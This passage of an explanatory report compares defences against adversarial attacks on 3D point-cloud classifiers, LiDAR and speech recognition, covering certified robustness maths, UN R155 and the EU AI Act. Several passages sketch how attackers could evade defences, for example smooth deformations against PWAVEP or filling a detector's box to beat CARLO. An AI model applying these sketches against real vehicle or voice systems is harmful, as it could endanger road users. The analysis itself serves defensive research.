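| Defence | ModelNet40 (computer models) | ScanObjectNN (real scans) |
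|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 87.4% |
| Outlier removal | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| DUP-Net | 54.2% | 77.2% |
| IF-Defense | 86.9% | 53.2% |
| Adversarial training | 88.8% | 87.3% |
| APC | 87.4% | 87.8% |

IF-Defense works well on complete, clean models but loses 34 percentage points of accuracy on real scans, probably because the scans have holes and measurement noise that make the surface network reconstruct the wrong shape. On the version of ScanObjectNN used here, IF-Defense reduced DGCNN's accuracy more than many attacks do after a simple outlier filter. A defence for a vehicle's sensor would have to handle much sparser data than these scans.

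Adversarial training for point clouds works as it does for speech. Sun, Koenig and colleagues found that PointNet's max pooling limits the benefit of adversarial training, because the description of the object depends on a few extreme values. A pooling method that sorts each feature's values and learns how to combine them raised accuracy under attack to 47%, a large improvement over ordinary PointNet, but the classifier was still wrong more than half the time.

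### Three recent methods

The newest defences intervene at different places: in the classifier's final layer, in the frequencies of the shape, and in the coordinates. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *3D-ANC*, work on the final layer. A classifier turns each object into a vector and compares it with one direction per class. If the vectors of two classes lie close together, a small perturbation can carry an object from one class to the other. 3D-ANC therefore keeps the class directions as far apart as possible, with the same angle between every pair. For K classes, the cosine of that angle is

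cos(angle) = −1 / (K − 1)

Three classes can be 120 degrees apart, but 40 classes can be only 91.5 degrees apart. The method lets the whole set of directions rotate during training, because the classes in ModelNet40 are unequal in size (about 900 chairs and fewer than a tenth as many bowls) and an unsuitable fixed orientation lowers accuracy. An additional loss pulls each object's vector towards the average of its class and away from the nearest other class. The method adds almost no computation. It raised DGCNN's accuracy on unaltered ModelNet40 objects from 88.9% to 90.9%, but lowered PointNet's accuracy on ShapeNet, a larger collection of computer models, from 78.6% to 74.1%.

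Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PWAVEP*, start from the idea that a perturbation that is hard to see has to vary quickly from point to point. They link each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and measure how unevenly a coordinate h changes along the links:

roughness = Σ over linked pairs of (hᵢ − hⱼ)²

If three linked points in a row have heights of 0, 0.03 and 0, the roughness is 0.0018. If the attacker instead raises all three from 0 to 0.03, the roughness is zero. The first change is a high-frequency spike, and the second is a smooth, low-frequency shift. PWAVEP uses wavelets, which describe such variation near a particular point, so it can filter one region without blurring the rest. It scores each point by how much its high-frequency components influence the classifier and by how unusual its distance from its neighbours is. It then deletes the top 1% of points and removes the most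 influential frequency band from the next 9%. PWAVEP requires no training and lowers accuracy on unaltered objects by about one percentage point. Li and colleagues report that it raises accuracy under attack from nearly 0% to 97%, but such high values occur mainly on ShapeNet. On ModelNet40, accuracy under attack ranges from 66% to 90% with the defence.

PWAVEP assumes that attacks add high-frequency noise, so an attacker could get around it by bending the object smoothly, as the cage-based attack does, which leaves little of that noise to remove. The published results hint at this. HiT-ADV, which deforms the surface smoothly, left the lowest accuracy on ModelNet40 after purification for three of the four classifiers.

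APC trains a small network to reverse the attack. The network receives the altered cloud x' and outputs a displacement C(x') for every point, so the classifier receives x' + C(x'). It learns from pairs of clean and altered objects to restore both the coordinates and the features the classifier computes from them. When APC was trained on one attack, PointNet's accuracy was 86.2% against that attack but 74.8% against the others. Training APC on three kinds of attack raised the average over all eleven attacks to 84.7%. APC takes 0.002 seconds per object, while IF-Defense takes 3.2 seconds.

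APC can also protect a classifier other than the one it was trained with, though less well than the paper suggests. When APC was trained with PointNet++ or DGCNN and then used to protect PointNet, accuracy on ModelNet40 was 77.2%, compared with 80.6% for IF-Defense. This contradicts the paper's claim that APC is consistently better than the alternatives in this setting.

### The same attack, three different results

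All three papers test DGCNN on ModelNet40 against SI-Adv, the attack that slides points along the surface. The table shows the classifier's accuracy, so higher values mean a better defence. A dash means the paper does not test the method.

| Defence | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | *APC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Outlier removal | 6.2% | 61.8% | 74.9% |
| DUP-Net | 8.1% | – | 42.2% |
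| IF-Defense | – | – | 82.4% |
| Diffusion purification | 13.5% | 75.7% | – |
| Adversarial training | 3.7% | – | 81.9% |
| PointCutMix | 41.9% | – | – |
| The paper's own method | 28.4% | 74.5% | 82.4% |

In the first column, 3D-ANC far outperforms outlier removal but does worse than PointCutMix, an older and simpler method. PointCutMix replaces part of one training object with points from another, which trains the classifier not to rely on any single part. 3D-ANC averages better across the four shape-preserving attacks in that comparison, 54.8% to 49.9%, mainly because it does very well against one of them. 3D-ANC's 28.4% is also partly due to outlier removal, which Huang and colleagues run before their classifier.

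With the outlier filter, accuracy is 6.2%, 61.8% and 74.9% against nominally the same attack on the same network. All three versions of the attack reduce the unprotected classifier's accuracy to nearly zero, but that doesn't show how wide a margin the wrong class wins by. One version may stop just past the boundary between two classes, where deleting a few points undoes it, while another continues until the wrong class has a wide lead. The clouds also differ in density, since Huang and colleagues use 2,048 points per object and *APC* uses 1,024. Whatever the cause, a defence's accuracy against a named attack means little without the attack's settings.

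Huang and colleagues report stronger-looking results, with 3D-ANC raising DGCNN's average accuracy under five other attacks from 27.2% to 80.9%. But some of their attacks were unusually weak even against unprotected networks, which makes them poor tests of a defence. HiT-ADV left the unprotected DGCNN with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 19.7% in *APC* and 1.3% in Li and colleagues' tests. Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack left PointNet with 64.4%, even though it had succeeded every time in its original targeted tests, which are harder.

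The figures for adversarial training differ even more, at 3.7% and 81.9%. In *APC*, the PGD attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained DGCNN only from 88.8% to 87.1%. Such a small loss is easier to explain if the adversarial examples were generated against the unprotected network, although a low limit on the perturbation could also contribute.

None of the three main evaluations includes an attack designed around the new defence. Such an attack would be straightforward for APC, because its network is small and differentiable. The attacker would minimise the loss of f(x' + C(x')) instead of f(x') and include the initial outlier filter in the optimisation. For PWAVEP, the attacker would add a penalty on high frequencies. For 3D-ANC, the attacker would have to account for the filter and aim at the fixed directions of the other classes. Until someone runs these attacks, the results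 show only that the new methods resist existing adversarial examples better than many older methods do.

### Checks on the sensor and the scene

Defences inside a LiDAR act before any classifier receives the points. High-frequency removal is in effect an adaptive attack on random timing and pulse fingerprints, because it works without knowing the timing or the code. A fingerprint can show that a pulse is false, but it can't restore an echo that the attacker's light has drowned out, so fingerprints reduced removal in Sato and colleagues' tests but didn't stop it.

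A vehicle could also raise an alarm when it detects such interference, but it is hard to set the alarm so that wet roads, glass and other LiDARs don't trigger it constantly.

Software can also check whether a scene is physically possible. A solid car blocks the laser, so few beams should pass through the box that a detector draws around it. An attacker who injects 200 points where a real car would return 2,000 leaves most beams free to reach the road behind. The 2020 study *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* used this contradiction to build a check named CARLO, and reported that it cut the average success rate of injection attacks to 5.5%. But the study assumed attackers with weak equipment. Someone who can inject 6,000 points in a chosen shape can fill the box and replace the echoes from behind it, which leaves much less of a contradiction to detect.

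The mirror-sheet attack leaves the opposite clue, a box with almost no points in it. Kobayashi and colleagues propose a defence named BBValidator and report that it stopped their attack in 100% of cases while keeping detection accuracy high. That result covers only the attack they built it to stop. Any check of this kind has to balance catching attacks against rejecting real objects. For example, a cruder rule that rejected every box with ten or fewer points would also reject about 10% of the labelled cars in KITTI, probably mostly those that are far away or partly hidden. An informed attacker could also exceed the threshold by putting a few reflective patches on the sheet or firing a few false points into the gap.

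### Deriving a guarantee from noise

A mathematical guarantee holds for every perturbation up to a certain size, so no attack within that limit can break it. The best-known method is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved its standard formula in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, classifies many noisy copies and returns the most frequent answer.

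Suppose that under this noise the leading class has probability at least p₁ and every other class has probability at most p₂. An attacker adds a perturbation δ of Euclidean length |δ|. The guarantee has to hold for any classifier that meets these bounds, so the derivation assumes the least favourable one.

Only the noise along the direction of δ matters. Let z be the noise in that direction, which is normal with standard deviation σ. Adding δ makes noisy copies with high z more likely than before and those with low z less likely. The leading class is therefore most vulnerable if it wins exactly when z is low. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal variable lies below a, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. To have probability p₁, the leading class must win whenever z < σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). The perturbation adds |δ| to z, so the probability falls to

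Φ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − |δ|/σ )

In the worst case, the runner-up wins exactly when z is high, and its probability rises to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p₂) + |δ|/σ )

The leading class stays ahead as long as the first expression is larger than the second. Since Φ always increases, it is enough to compare the terms in brackets:

Φ⁻¹(p₁) − |δ|/σ > Φ⁻¹(p₂) + |δ|/σ

|δ| < R = σ/2 · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.64, so R = 1.46σ. A perturbation of length σ leaves the leading class with a probability of at least 0.61 and the runner-up with at most 0.26, while at length 1.46σ the two probabilities could be equal.

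This radius is small for a point cloud. The perturbations in Xiang and colleagues' attack on PointNet had an average length of 0.3032. For the guarantee to cover a perturbation of that length with these probabilities, σ would have to be 0.3032/1.46, or about 0.21. On a car 4.5 metres long, this noise would move every point at random by about 47 centimetres along each axis, and the classifier would still have to recognise the car nine times out of ten.

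The exact probabilities are also unknown, so the defender has to estimate them from samples. Suppose the classifier gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies. With 99.9% confidence, p₁ is then at least 0.9931, and R is 2.46σ if we assume the runner-up has all the remaining probability. With 10,000 copies, R rises only to 3.20σ. According to *APC*, smoothing defences for point clouds need 100 to 10,000 passes through the classifier. At the 4.2 milliseconds per object that Huang and colleagues measured for DGCNN, 10,000 passes would take 42 seconds, while a LiDAR produces a new scan every tenth of a second.

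### Counting the points an attacker may change

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same if an attacker changes only a limited number of points. This suits attacks that move a few points very far, whereas a limit on total movement does not. The classifier draws k of the n points at random, names the object from this sample alone, repeats this many times, and returns the most frequent answer.

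Suppose an attacker replaces t of the n points. A random sample avoids all of them with probability

q = C(n − t, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. Samples that avoid the changed points give the same answers as before. In the worst case, every other sample turns from the leading class to the runner-up. The first loses at most 1 − q and the second gains at most 1 − q, so the answer is safe if

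p₁ − p₂ > 2 · (1 − q)

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, q must be above 0.575. For a cloud of 1,024 points and samples of 16, the guarantee then holds even if an attacker moves any 34 points to any position. That would be close to useful, since Kim and colleagues' attack moved 36 points on average to fool an ordinary PointNet. But the classifier has to recognise the object from 16 points. If it needs 64, the same probabilities guarantee the answer against only 8 changed points.

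PointGuard also covers added and deleted points, with slightly different counts. Its strength is that it ignores how far a point moves, so a point moved a metre above the roof counts as one change, just as a millimetre shift does. It therefore gives almost no protection against an attack that moves every point slightly, such as the original one by Xiang and colleagues. A bound on total movement describes that kind of attack better.

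### Why transcripts and physical attacks are harder to cover

Smoothing requires a recogniser to give the same answer most of the time under noise, which rarely happens with full transcripts. If a recogniser has a 95% chance of getting each of 20 words right under noise, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole transcript right only 36% of the time. The other transcripts may each be wrong in a different way, so voting on whole transcripts guarantees little or nothing. Voting on each word separately requires aligning transcripts of different lengths, because one inserted word shifts all the words after it. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) combines noise, speech enhancement and word-by-word voting. In its adaptive tests, only attacks with very high distortion broke the strongest version, but these experiments don't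 prove that the defence resists every possible perturbation.

Longer recordings are also harder to protect. A perturbation with an average amplitude r in each of 80,000 samples has a Euclidean length of r · √80,000, or about 283r. For the radius R = 1.46σ to cover that length, the noise would need 193 times the amplitude of the perturbation. In the 40 dB attack on Whisper, the perturbation has 1% of the speech's amplitude, so the noise would need almost twice the amplitude of the speech. Whisper already gets about a third of the words wrong when noise is as strong as the speech.

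A guarantee is more realistic if a device tests only whether a recording contains a particular command, such as "unlock the door", because there are then two possible answers instead of countless transcripts. Wu and colleagues obtained guarantees of this simpler kind for AudioPure on single spoken commands. The noise would still limit the guarantee to perturbations much fainter than those in most attacks through loudspeakers.

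The guarantee still holds when an attack passes through a loudspeaker or sensor, because it applies to the difference that reaches the model. But a physical attacker does not have to keep that difference small. A nearby loudspeaker can produce a difference larger than any practical radius, and Liao and colleagues' resynthesised speech can sound almost the same as the original while its samples differ greatly. A laser that removes 90% of a car's points goes far beyond a guarantee that covers 34 changes in a cloud of 1,024 points. These guarantees also apply to classifiers of isolated objects. For a vehicle's detector, the defender would have to prove, for every object in every scan, that no box disappears, appears or moves too far.

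## Incident records, official rules and deployed products

A laboratory success rate doesn't measure how often criminals use an attack. Accident reports and device logs could show this, but these attacks are hard to recognise afterwards. After a high-frequency removal attack, an investigator could see the scattered points in the raw LiDAR scans, but if the vehicle stored only a list of detected objects, the log would show an empty road, as it would after an ordinary detection failure. A voice assistant that keeps only transcripts would record a normal command such as "open the door", and its owner might conclude that the device had misheard someone.

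A lack of reported attacks would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had tried one. Suppose each attack had a 5% chance of being recognised and made public. The chance that none became public would be about 60% (0.95¹⁰) for ten attacks, but only 0.6% for a hundred. The 5% is invented, but the example shows that a lack of reports is better evidence against frequent attacks than against rare ones.

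Criminals also have cheaper and easier options than Sato and colleagues' laser device, which is expensive and hard to build. Someone who wants to stop an automated car can stand in front of it. An attack that nobody uses may be impractical, or it may work well but not yet be worth the trouble.

The most useful records may not be public. The vehicle cybersecurity rules of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), require manufacturers to build in the means to analyse attempted and successful attacks. Manufacturers must also report their monitoring findings, including new attacks, at least once a year to the authority that approves their vehicles. The regulation does not require anyone to publish these reports.

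### Where a wrong transcript or a missed object can do harm

Whether a wrong output causes harm depends on the safeguards between the model and the action. A safeguard is most useful if the attacker can't reach it by the same route as the model. For example, if a car asks the driver to confirm a risky voice command by speaking, an attacker who controls a loudspeaker in the cabin can play "yes" as well. Confirming with a button on the steering wheel avoids this problem, and so does a rule that the doors stay locked while the car is moving, whatever the recogniser outputs.

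Checking the speaker's voice should stop many commands played in a stranger's voice. It may help less against a universal perturbation like the one from Ziv and colleagues, because the driver's own voice would still be in the recording and the check might accept it.

In air-traffic control, the main safeguard is that people hear the speech themselves. Pilots repeat a controller's instructions, and the controller listens for mistakes. A perturbation that changes only the transcript leaves the spoken words intelligible, so both would still hear the correct instruction. The risk is greater if software uses the transcript to check the pilot's reply and warn the controller of errors, because a false transcript could suppress a warning the controller relies on.

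A person who answers an emergency call can hear the caller as well as read the transcript, so the transcript matters more if software uses it to rank waiting calls before anyone answers. An empty transcript, which is the easiest kind for an attacker to produce, could move an urgent call down the queue. The service could guard against this by sending every call with an empty or confused transcript straight to a person. An attacker would also need to get the adversarial audio into someone else's call, for instance by playing it near the caller.

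In medical dictation, the usual safeguard is a doctor who reads the transcript. This works well against nonsense but less well against plausible errors, such as "fifty milligrams" in place of "fifteen". Prescription software that checks doses could catch some of these. An attacker who can edit the stored recording may also be able to edit the transcript, which is much simpler. Adversarial sound is therefore mainly a concern when the attacker can only play it in the room.

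Robots and drones that use LiDAR face the same problem as cars, but at different speeds. A slow warehouse robot can stop within centimetres, and a bumper that cuts the motor on contact works even if the LiDAR fails to detect the obstacle. A fast drone can't rely on contact, so it needs a camera, radar or another sensor that covers the same direction, and software that slows the drone or makes it hover when the sensor readings conflict.

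### What the vehicle rules require

Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer needs two kinds of approval. The first covers its processes for finding risks, testing vehicles and responding to attacks, and lasts at most three years. The second is for each type of vehicle. To get it, the manufacturer must assess every threat in the regulation's annex and any other relevant risk, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing". The authority then tests a sample of the protective measures on a real vehicle, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. The authority is therefore less likely to test for laser attacks if the manufacturer rated them as a low risk.

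Two entries in the annex resemble the attacks on LiDAR, although the annex does not mention adversarial examples. One covers interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. The other covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and gives the example of a magnet held against a sensor on the gearbox.

The protective measures that the annex lists for these threats don't fit a roadside laser, which needs no access to the vehicle's computers. For interference, the annex prescribes security controls on systems with remote access, and for physical manipulation, measures against unauthorised access. It also suggests comparing data from different sources, which could expose a false or missing object, but it does so in the entries on falsified driving data, such as a changed mileage reading.

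Despite this mismatch, the regulation still requires manufacturers to use another appropriate measure if a listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. The manufacturer proposes the measure and the authority judges it. The countries present later voted unanimously for an amendment to improve the explanations and examples of spoofing threats, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The current spoofing examples still cover only false messages, such as those from other vehicles or positioning satellites, and not false laser echoes.

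The regulation sets no numerical threshold, such as a maximum share of scans in which an attacker may hide a pedestrian. Approval authorities must tell each other what minimum performance levels they have adopted for each requirement, but they do so through a secure database, so an outsider can't easily find out whether any authority has set a level for attacks on sensors.

*UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne, states that the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. The United States is not a party to the underlying agreement, so the regulation does not govern robotaxi approval there.

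The regulation also requires manufacturers to watch for new vulnerabilities, including in vehicles already on the road, and to deal with those that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe". Researchers' warnings, like those Sato and colleagues sent before publishing, are an obvious source for this monitoring. But the regulation does not require manufacturers to answer researchers or announce a fix, so the carmaker that asked Sato and colleagues for a delay may never tell the public what it found.

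### Industry standards

According to VicOne, manufacturers widely use the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 to meet Regulation 155. The regulation does not require the standard. A footnote only cites it, along with two safety standards, as an example of the risk-assessment knowledge that approval authorities should have.

ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification published as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), covers the safety of AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It deals with unsafe vehicle behaviour that results from inadequate AI outputs, among other causes. The manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The document has sections on testing AI components, on virtual and physical tests, and on collecting data from vehicles in use. The section on "metrics, measurements and threshold design" is in the chapter on deriving safety requirements. That placement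 suggests that developers set thresholds for their own system instead of taking a fixed number from the document.

A company's safety and security teams could both overlook an attack on a LiDAR sensor. The safety team may test how often the detector misses pedestrians in ordinary traffic, while the security team protects the vehicle's networks and software updates. A laser that erases a pedestrian's points causes a safety failure without breaking into the vehicle's networks or software, so one of the teams has to take responsibility for this kind of attack.

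### Adversarial examples in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's web page *Article 15*, which gives the text and a summary, lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must take measures to prevent. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the summary mentions no similar duty to state how often attacks succeed.

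The Act places adversarial examples under cybersecurity and accidental errors under robustness, whereas machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" for both. The legal distinction can be hard to apply to perception. In the study by Li and colleagues, detectors often missed people carrying bulky objects even when the combination was random. Missing a pedestrian who happens to carry a large box would be a robustness problem, but it would be a cybersecurity problem if the pedestrian had chosen the box to fool the detector, even though the sensor would record the same points.

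The term "adversarial example" may also leave out some of the most effective physical attacks. NIST describes an adversarial example as similar to the original input, for instance by some measure of distance. It counts LiDAR data as a kind of image, so a cloud with slightly shifted points fits the definition well. If a laser removes a whole pedestrian from the cloud, the result is much less similar to the original and resembles jamming more than a subtle change to the input. Regulation 155 lists interference with sensors but not adversarial examples, while the Act does the reverse. The Act's cybersecurity requirement could still cover jamming if read broadly, because its list of attacks is not exhaustive.

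For cars, this question is mostly theoretical at present, because Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply to them directly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act that includes the July 2026 changes, lists motor vehicles in Section B of the first annex. Only a few articles apply to Section B products, and Article 15 is not one of them. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain new vehicle rules on AI safety components. That duty has applied since 27 July 2026, but it does not affect manufacturers until such rules exist.

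The 2026 amendments extended this treatment to more machines. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, they moved the machinery regulation, which covers many robots, from Section A to Section B because applying it alongside the AI Act might have caused overlaps. Section B also includes drones covered by the EU's civil aviation regulation.

| Product | Place in the Act | Does Article 15 apply directly? | Start date |
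|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and lorries | Annex I, Section B | No | – |
| Robots under the machinery regulation | Annex I, Section B | No | – |
| Drones under the aviation regulation | Annex I, Section B | No | – |
| AI that classifies emergency calls | Annex III | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in medical devices | Annex I, Section A | Yes, with possible limits | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments delayed the start date for Annex III systems by 16 months from 2 August 2026, and for Annex I systems by 12 months from 2 August 2027. Another change could limit the requirements for medical devices, because it lets the Commission restrict requirements such as Article 15 where the rules for a product already give equal or better protection.

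Speech recognition is high-risk only in some uses. The entry on emergency calls covers AI intended to evaluate and classify calls or to set priorities for sending help. A program that only transcribes calls for a human operator may fall outside it. Similarly, a doctor's use of dictation software may not be enough to make it a medical device.

In-car voice control is even less likely to qualify. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, says in its introduction that a system intended only for user assistance or convenience does not fulfil a safety function. That description fits a voice command that changes the music better than one that affects how the car drives.

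A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities, which would include many emergency-call systems, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### Why Article 15 gives no pass mark

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity but does not give a number. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and discusses the implications for future standards, benchmarks and measurement methods. The standards meant to turn the legal requirements into practical steps are late, and the European Union gave this as one reason for the 2026 amendments. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported that several had gone out for public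 consultation in the spring and others were in the final stages of approval.

According to NIST, some modern encryption comes with a proof of security under stated conditions, but widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proof. Most defences are used because they seem to work in practice. Passing a test today could therefore be weak evidence that a product will resist next year's attacks, unless the authority keeps updating the test. NIST's guidelines are voluntary, so they can't fill the gap in the law.

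A threshold would also need an exact definition of failure. The same detector could pass a limit on false car detections under the strict overlap rule in ATLAS and fail it under the lenient one in Sato and colleagues' simulation. A test of hidden pedestrians would have to specify the attacker's equipment, the car's speed and the distance by which the detector must find the person. If the test only averaged results over all scans, a detector could pass by finding the pedestrian in 90% of them, even if it missed the person in every scan over the last 20 metres.
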